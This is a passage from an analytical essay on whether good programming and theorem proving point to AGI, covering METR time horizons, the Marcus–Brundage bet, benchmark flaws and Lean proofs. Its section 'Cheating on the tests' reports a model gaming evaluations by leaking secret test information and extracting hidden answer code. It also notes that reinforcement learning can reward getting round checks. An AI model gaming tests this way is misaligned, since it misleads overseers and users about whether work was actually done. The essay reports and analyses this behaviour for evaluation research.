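Writing a C compiler is a long task, but its goal is clear because a published standard defines the language. Other tasks begin with a vague request, and the worker has to define the goal. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of forecasts, gives the example of making an original text adventure from one paragraph of instructions. The game must offer at least ten hours of play, and the forecaster must consider it as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an existing text adventure. No standard defines a good text adventure, so an AI system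 would have to work out what the player wants.

Novelty also separates good work from bad. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2026 interview that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving a conjecture (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He thinks AGI must be able to come up with such conjectures, because it must match the highest levels of human creativity. Most professional mathematicians never do this, so his standard for AGI is higher than that of a strong professional.

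A good worker also notices mistakes. When a program does not compile, an AI agent gets an error message it can respond to. No such message appeared when a position was illegal in the chess puzzles described in the previous section, and Claude Code never checked. A related ability is learning from one's own failed attempts, which the research organisation Epoch AI tests with a complex board game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems seem to struggle with this kind of learning.

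Finally, good work does not need somebody else to repair it. Another forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* was about AI making a visual novel, a simple game in which the player chooses how a story continues, from a single paragraph. By August 2026, the online shop Steam sold several that their makers advertised as made almost entirely by AI. The forecaster suspected that most had taken more human effort than writing one paragraph. A game that a person has corrected scene by scene might be as enjoyable as one that AI made without such help, but it is much weaker evidence of what the AI can do.

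A machine can have some of these qualities without the others, so "good" covers several barriers that a machine might overcome at different times. Reliability and length are the easiest to measure.

### Reliability over long tasks

At the error rate of 1% per step used in the previous section, an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would have to cut its error rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%, since 0.99 to the power 1/100 is about 0.9999. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would complete 90%. It could also reach 90% at its original error rate by catching and correcting nine mistakes in ten, so noticing errors matters a great deal in long tasks.

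Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a human an hour.

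METR's measure covers only some kinds of good work. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the tasks are fairly cleanly specified, so they are weak evidence of how well AI handles vague requests. He adds that METR times people who are new to the code they work on. Someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, which would make the AI look less impressive.

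The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, with *h* as their half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success, so an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

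The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *h* × log₂(1/p). At 80% the horizon is about a third of *h*, the ratio given earlier, and at 99% it is about a seventieth. The 50% horizon therefore has to double about six times for models to go from completing half of the tasks of a given length to completing 99% of them. Ord estimated that this would take about four years at the seven-month doubling time known in 2025. At the four-month doubling time that Wiblin reports for more recent models, it would take about two. Considering only reliability, the wait between the easy version and the demanding one, which Soares left open, is a few years on this model.

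The wait may be longer, because the formula is too optimistic about high reliability. It was fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicting an 80% horizon of 19 minutes from a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, when the actual figure was 15. The error was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From this, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the article reports 27. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a success rate of 94% rather than 80%.

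The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Suppose Opus 4.5 always completed half of the tasks of any given length, and its chance of completing the others halved with every 37 minutes of task length. It would then complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and just over 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches the reported figures. No real model is quite like this, but Wiblin says METR internally uses the rule of thumb that a model completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon every time, a third sometimes and a third never.

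Repeated attempts at the same task provide more direct evidence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Differences between tasks would produce this pattern, though some of the agreement may have another cause, such as a technical fault that affected every run launched together.

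Ord has since abandoned the idea of a constant failure rate. In 2026 he concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which might mean that they settle into the work or recover from mistakes. Zhao shows mathematically that this does not follow from METR's curves. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of easier and harder tasks could produce the type of curve METR fits, whether the failure rate within each task is falling, constant or rising. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. To find out how the failure rate changes within a task, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths.

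Two models can have the same 50% horizon of eight hours but be "good" in different senses. One succeeds on half of its attempts at every eight-hour task, while the other always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. The first needs more attempts and somebody to pick out the successful ones. More attempts will not help the second, which lacks something the remaining tasks require. A list of those tasks would support Carlsmith's reply that the tasks AI cannot do are themselves tangible gaps.

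### Whether any evidence could count against the argument

Suppose a system passes a demanding programming test but is plainly nowhere near AGI. A defender of premise 3 can dismiss this apparent counterexample by saying that the system's programming must have been a bad version. But if no programming counts as good until AGI comes with it, premise 3 is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. Sceptics make the same mistake, known as the AI effect, when they decide that a task doesn't require intelligence because a machine can now do it.

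The charge is fair for the original passage, since Soares gave no standard for "good" there. However, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he summed up his position on timing as "wanna bet?", and a bet would have forced him and Carlsmith to write down what they meant. Carlsmith was open to the idea but wanted to work out his own view first.

More generally, people can answer the charge by fixing the standard before anyone knows the result. They have to say which tasks count, how many attempts a system gets, what score it needs, how much money and human help it may use, and who decides. Without such terms, even a forecast whose date has passed is hard to grade. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, rates this "mostly false" and notes that AI's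 uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate.

Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* includes a forecast that is easy to grade. He and his co-forecasters gave a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents would be able to do software tasks of eight hours or more with a success rate of at least 50%, and they named METR's evaluations as evidence. Claude Mythos has already met that standard, with a horizon of 16 hours. Because the forecast specified the success rate, nobody can now object that 50% is a bad version of the task.

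A definite standard can still leave the main question unanswered. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, and called this an objective way to say "codes like Taelin". The same review marks his forecast false. If he had been right, a machine would have matched one expert at proving theorems, but we still wouldn't have known whether it could do everything else, because his definition assumed premise 3.

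### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, has tried several times to get optimists to commit themselves. Musk did not answer his offers, but Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. For the odds to be fair, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure he would win.

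They tried to rule out several kinds of bad version. Ten separate systems would not qualify, though developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task. Each task should require only modest resources, and they suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it.

| Task | Human level | What the wording leaves open |
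|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | How many films and questions |
| Do the same for new novels | Ordinary adult | How many novels and questions |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | How engaging they must be |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Which games |
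| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | How many briefs |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | How difficult the program is |
| Write books, screenplays and scientific discoveries worthy of major prizes (three tasks) | The most proficient people | Almost everything, since these are matters of taste and judgement |
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | The most proficient people | Little, since success means 20 papers out of 20 |

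Discussion made the standard for the last task more precise. The task originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or close to them, and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20.

The programming task did not get the same treatment. One reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that an operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a newsletter website, and that 10,000 lines in one language may contain hundreds of times as much logic as in another. Another complained that the bet has no rule about repeated success, so a single lucky result might count. The programming task includes the word "reliably", which addresses this, but the legal brief task does not.

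No panel has ruled on the bet yet. Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". This is weak evidence, because he is a party to the bet and did not go through the tasks one by one. For programming, the result depends largely on how "bug-free" is read. The C compilers that AI agents wrote have faults, but so does most human software of that size. A literal reading would therefore hold AI to a stricter standard than human professionals meet.

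In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The site's forecasts for individual tasks were much more favourable to AI, though with a later deadline. The forecasts were 99% that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and 90% that it would convert arbitrary proofs.

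Marcus could also win even if AGI had arrived. A system that did the other seven tasks perfectly, but could not write a prizewinning book or screenplay or make a Nobel-level discovery, would still be one task short of the required eight. Nearly all capable humans would fail those three tasks too. Both men agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, but failure would not rule it out.

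The individual tasks are more useful for testing premise 3 than the total. If a system wrote reliable code and converted all 20 proofs but could not follow a film or learn a new video game, good programming and good formal mathematics would not be very close to AGI. If it passed all of these within a few months, Soares's claim would look much more plausible. Either result would be informative because Marcus and Brundage wrote the list in 2024, before they could know which tasks AI systems would pass first.

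## Robust programming

Marcus and Brundage's bet requires more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, a standard that few human professionals meet. A fairer test of "good" programming is what an employer expects of an experienced engineer. Her code passes its tests and does what the person who asked for it meant. It handles inputs that nobody foresaw, and attackers cannot easily misuse it. It fits her company's large existing codebase, and other engineers can understand and change it years later. Code with all five properties is *robust*.

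Soares wrote only "good", so this list of five properties is a reconstruction. Its advantage is that it doesn't mention general intelligence. A system could have all five properties and still be far from AGI, so evidence about programming could count against premise 3.

### One small request

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells an engineer that some customers are paying twice and asks her to stop it. The engineer adds a rule that rejects a payment if the same customer paid the same amount in the previous five minutes. She tests it by sending two identical payments, and only the first goes through.

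The code passes its test but does not do what the manager meant. A customer who buys identical gift cards for two nephews, a minute apart, now gets an error message. The manager wanted to block accidental repeats, such as a double click on the payment button, and let deliberate ones through. A better design gives each checkout its own identifier and charges the customer once per identifier.

That design can still fail on an input nobody thought to test. If a customer double-clicks and the two requests reach two of the shop's servers at once, each server looks for an earlier payment, finds none and charges the card. Engineers call this a race condition, and a test that sends the second request after the first has finished will never trigger it.

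The manager did not mention security, but the engineer has to think about it. If the identifiers are consecutive numbers, an attacker can guess the next thousand and use them up, and other customers' payments will fail. Long random identifiers prevent this.

The new code also has to fit the rest of the shop's software. Monthly subscriptions may use the same payment function without going through a checkout, so they have no identifier. If the new code rejects payments without one, every subscription stops renewing. To avoid this, the engineer has to know about the subscription code or look for it.

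Whether the code is maintainable becomes clear only later, such as when a colleague adds a new payment method a year on. He can reuse the rule against double charges if it is in one place, with a note explaining it. But if the engineer copied the rule into three places, the colleague may update only two, and some customers will pay twice again.

Most of the difficulty lies in thinking of these failures, since anyone could then write a test for each. AI systems usually face an easier version of the problem. For example, Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a METR task that also involves preventing duplicate payments, across time zones and currencies. Human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to complete it, but it comes with a 3,000-word specification, so somebody has already worked out what the manager wants.

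### METR's time horizons

METR's series of time horizons is the best-known measure of progress in AI programming. For most of its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The software blog emptysqua.re gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores them.

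*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three years later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about 90 times as long.

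| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week, on newer tasks | Not comparable with the rows above |

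The figure for Mythos is a lower bound because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks that determined its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

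These numbers are much less precise than they look. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR on the estimate for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The human times are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

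The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to the larger set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. METR then corrected a calculation error in March 2026, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The overall rise is not in doubt. At the recent pace, an error of a factor of two amounts to about four months of progress.

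A greater limitation is that the horizons cover only part of robust programming. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences METR had acknowledged between these tasks and real work. A program scores every result, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. In the shop example, such scoring would detect the race condition only if whoever wrote the task had thought of it, and it would not detect a rule copied into three places. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring considers the whole result instead of only running tests.

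### Games, apps and the Bun port

Many programmers changed their minds about AI agents in late 2025, after using newly released ones. According to Wiblin, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and programmer, dismissed agents as slop in October but said two months later, after Claude Opus 4.5 had come out, that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Users of Opus 4.5 posted entire games and apps that it had built from a single short prompt, working independently for 10 or 20 hours.

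Those projects began with vague requests, which METR's tasks mostly don't test. But people are more likely to post successes than failures. A short request for a game can also be satisfied in thousands of ways, whereas most ways to carry out the shop manager's equally short request are wrong.

Sceptics had argued that agents would not do significant jobs until they became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually, or gained some other major improvement. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles before agents became useful. He thinks more data and computing power made mistakes at each step rare enough for programmers to save time by delegating well-specified tasks. Continual learning was evidently not needed for this, though it may be needed for other work.

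A more demanding example is the port of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and which many other developers' software depends on. To port a program is to rewrite it in another language while keeping its behaviour the same. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes a port to the programming language Rust that took 11 days with AI. The parts of the new version have to work together, so an agent that could write only isolated functions could not complete the port.

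A port also removes some of the hardest problems. The old program defines what the new one should do, so developers don't have to interpret a vague request. They can check unusual inputs by running both versions and comparing the results. Rust also helps with security, because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that attackers exploit.

The Bun port is therefore good evidence that AI can write a large, coherent program to a very detailed standard, but not that AI could have designed Bun, since people had already made the main decisions. Sumner also knew the code better than anyone, and someone less familiar with it might have needed much longer to direct the agents and check their work. He is also not neutral, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025.

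### Cheating on the tests

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tests without doing the work. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

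Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest corresponds to nearly seven working weeks. The estimates differ so much because METR has few long tasks and the horizon depends heavily on their results. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that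 Sol was not significantly better at software than the other leading models.

How to count cheating depends on the question. For robust programming, these attempts are failures, and 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures. If the shop manager's engineer had tampered with the test for double charges to make it pass, customers would still be paying twice. Someone interested in what Sol is capable of could object to counting cheating as failure, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding the shortcut may even have required considerable skill.

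Developers may be able to reduce this kind of cheating fairly easily. METR believes that how often it happens depends partly on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions, as well as on the model. However, reinforcement learning may encourage cheating, since a model that gets round a check in training receives the same reward as one that solves the problem. Better checks leave fewer opportunities to cheat, but the people who write them have to foresee each loophole, just as the engineer had to foresee the double click.

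### What passing a test leaves out

A cheating model gets undeserved credit, but a faulty test can also fail a correct solution. Both problems affect SWE-bench, for years the most widely quoted benchmark of AI programming. SWE-bench gives a system the code of a real open-source project and a user's report of a bug. The system writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if the program then passes tests based on the fix that people had made.

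SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that human reviewers had approved. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the user's report. A flawless programmer could therefore have failed up to a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability.

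The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so it cannot show how many of the other 362 had faulty tests. Overly lenient tests would be more common among those, since a wrong patch can pass them. OpenAI's July 2026 article *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also reports flawed tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark intended to replace the first. Developers now quote other benchmarks. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reports scores on FrontierSWE v2 of 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, and 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. These are the company's own results, and whether the tests behind them are sounder will remain unknown until someone audits them.

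Even a correct test leaves out much of what a project's owners care about. In open-source projects, maintainers (volunteers or employees) review each proposed patch and decide whether to merge it into the official code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poorly written or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a system that scores 80% on the benchmark would write an acceptable patch for about 40% of the problems.

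This is close to a direct measurement of whether AI code fits an existing codebase, but it needs two qualifications. Maintainers reject many human patches too, so half is a bad result only relative to what people achieve on the same problems. Human contributors also usually revise a rejected patch after reading the comments, and an agent that could correct its patch after one round of comments would be nearly as useful as one that got it right the first time.

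### AI programming inside companies

Companies that use AI agents every day have better evidence on real programming than any benchmark provides, and some have begun to publish it. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the coding agents its researchers use in their own work. The agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

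If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, doubling task length would have reduced success from 46% to about 21%. The actual drop was much smaller, so the kind of task probably matters more than its length. OpenAI's breakdown supports this. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run models for users and 29% when building environments for training and testing. Code that serves users has to work with a lot of existing software and keep working under heavy use, so the 25% may partly reflect the properties that benchmarks miss.

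OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff now delegate harder work, but overstate how much of the job an agent could do if staff keep back the tasks they expect it to fail. The researchers do find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep the agents for three months. But the respondents think they are still better than AI at judging code quality.

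These success rates look low beside METR's results. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. According to Faisal's summary of Naam's calculation, the time horizon for real tasks at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart give about five and eleven hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

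Part of this gap may come from measuring task length differently. METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a programmer who knows the code and needs only a tenth of the time, as Wiblin thought possible in some cases, a working week by METR's measure could be about four hours by OpenAI's. Agents at OpenAI succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so most of the gap at the 50% level could disappear, but a tenfold correction would not remove the gap at 80%. Real work apparently contains many short tasks at which agents are still unreliable, and benchmarks contain few of them.

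*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks were not specifically about programming, so the result is better evidence about the value of benchmark scores than about programming ability.

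A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. The extra code might be of poor quality, but a simpler explanation is that programming is only part of the work of releasing software, and if AI speeds up that part alone, the rest becomes the bottleneck. The title of a 2026 paper by He and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, describes one such bottleneck.

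*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* calls this effect by its name in computer science, Amdahl's law. If writing code takes up a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. An increase of 180% means that *s* is 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30% if writing code made up about 36% of the work, which is quite plausible. With that share, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. The match proves little, because 180% is the largest increase in the study, and more activity does not always mean more useful code. But it does show that a small rise in releases is compatible with AI writing perfectly good code.

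It also suggests why the request about double charges would still take time. An agent could write either version of the rule in minutes, but someone would still have to ask the manager about gift cards, find out how subscriptions work and decide whether the change was safe to release. If agents cannot do these things, they lack part of robust programming, but if they can and companies have not yet let them, the organisation is causing the delay.

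### How much of the definition AI meets

By November 2026, AI had met the standard of a strong human professional on some parts of the definition and fallen short on others.

| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does what a clear specification requires | Largely met, for many tasks of up to about a week, but without high reliability |
| Does what the person meant | Not met: models sometimes satisfy the test instead, and do worse when scoring covers the whole result |
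| Copes with unforeseen inputs | Partly met: good results where an older program or hidden tests define the right behaviour |
| Is secure | Largely unmeasured by the main programming benchmarks |
| Fits a large existing codebase | Not consistently met, though the Bun port shows that it is possible |
| Stays maintainable for years | Unmeasured |

METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and Anthropic says that its restricted model Claude Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more known vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 in an internal test. These results measure how well models find weaknesses when asked. Writing secure code unprompted is a different skill, which the engineer in the example needed in order to choose random identifiers when nobody had mentioned attackers. To test this skill, researchers could give ordinary requests like the manager's to agents and human engineers, then pay security experts to attack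 the resulting code.

No one has measured maintainability over several years, because agents have been able to complete substantial projects on their own only since about the end of 2025, and no large program written mainly by such agents is old enough. To test it, one group of engineers could inherit software written by AI and another could inherit similar software written by people, and both would make the same changes a few years later. The time they needed and the faults they introduced would show which code was easier to maintain. Anthropic may learn the answer first, since Claude now writes most of the company's code, but Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detailed data about its use of AI than OpenAI and Google have.

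Handling vague requests is the one part of robust programming that is hard to test properly, because somebody has to judge whether the result is what the person wanted. METR tried such a test in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was still "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Designing an evaluation takes research judgement as well as programming, so a good engineer might fail this test too.

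Soares's argument depends heavily on which of these properties "good" includes. If good programming means meeting a clear specification on long tasks, machines can already do most of it, and they got there without the continual learning that many researchers consider necessary for AGI, which would count against premise 3. If it means robust programming, machines can't do it yet and the premise remains open. The main thing they still lack is knowledge of what the manager wants, how the rest of the company's software works and what a future colleague will need. An engineer learns these things by working at the company for a while. An agent might need the same ability to learn on the job, as premise 3 would suggest, or it might need only better access to the company's documents and permission to ask questions.

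## Theorem proving

Much of the shop engineer's difficulty was finding out what her manager wanted. Soares's other example, theorem proving, mostly avoids this problem. A theorem is a mathematical statement with a proof, which is a chain of logical steps from accepted starting points, called axioms, to the statement. People can write both the statement and the proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and within a day other people had confirmed the proof on their own computers.

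### A short proof in Lean

The proof assistant Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, and its use soon spread to mathematics. This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat)
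    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first four lines state the theorem. They introduce two natural numbers, *m* and *n*, and assume that each is even. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the assumption labelled `hm` is that some natural number *a* makes *m* equal to 2*a*. The fourth line is the claim that *m* + *n* is also twice some number. The proof starts after the word `by`, and Lean tracks what remains to be proved after each line.

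| Line | What it does | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | Calls the number in the first assumption *a* and labels the equation *m* = 2*a* as `ha` | Some *c* makes *m* + *n* equal to 2*c* |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | Does the same for *n*, with *b* and `hb` | The same |
| `exists a + b` | Proposes *a* + *b* as the number *c* | *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*) |
| `rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]` | Replaces *m* with 2*a* and *n* with 2*b*, then multiplies out the bracket | Nothing, because both sides are now 2*a* + 2*b* |

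Only the third line takes thought, because the author has to come up with *a* + *b*. If the author left `hb` out of the last line, Lean would report an error and show the equation it could not prove, 2*a* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b*.

Lean turns these instructions into a complete proof in which every step applies a basic logical rule, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

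The kernel checks the proof only against the statement as written. Suppose the author had typed `c` instead of `2 * c` at the end of the fourth line. The theorem would then be only that *m* + *n* equals some number, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it. Someone who saw only that the file had passed would not notice the mistake.

Before this proof could begin, people had to define even numbers, decide that a theorem about their sums was worth proving, and state it in Lean. Mathematics therefore involves at least four activities: inventing definitions, choosing which statements are worth proving, translating informal mathematics into a formal language, and proving a given statement.

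### Search and training

If a prover has ten plausible next lines at each step, there are 100 million possible eight-step proofs. A language model trained on existing proofs can rank the lines, and if the right one is always among its top two, only 256 possibilities remain. A search program tries the most promising line in the proof assistant Lean, reads the error or the new goal, and either continues from there or goes back and tries another line. GPT-f worked roughly like this in Metamath.

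Newer systems work more like programmers. In a test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model gets Lean, along with a program for algebra and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It can write long files, keep notes and delegate parts of the work to other agents. It can also work out an argument in English before writing it in Lean.

Lean is also a much better source of rewards for reinforcement learning than ordinary software tests. The engineer's first rule against double charges passed its test but failed on a case she had not tried, whereas a Lean proof about all natural numbers covers every case. Apart from bugs in Lean, a model can earn the reward only by proving the statement. The developer does not need to know whether the statement is true, because Lean can check a proof of the statement or of its negation.

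Wiblin reports that METR and others think the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest is how much feedback a system gets on whether it is succeeding. Lean gives feedback on every line. But it cannot help when every attempt at a problem fails, so developers need problems of graded difficulty. A system also earns a reward for proving the wrong theorem if somebody has mistranslated the statement into Lean.

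### Proofs written for people

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose mixed with formulas. They leave out steps that a specialist can fill in and cite earlier results without proving them again, which makes the proofs much shorter. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

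Prose proofs are much harder to check. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to repair the proof, which eventually ran to more than 500 pages. It was not formally verified until November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. When OpenAI entered a challenge with ten research-level problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A developer who trains a model on prose proofs therefore needs people or another model to grade them, and either can accept a wrong proof because it is well written.

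An advantage of prose proofs is that they can explain why a theorem is true. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out, convincing people and explaining used to be the same act, since only someone who followed a proof could check it. Lean can check a proof that nobody has followed, and several 2026 results have convinced mathematicians without explaining much to them.

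### Proving a given statement

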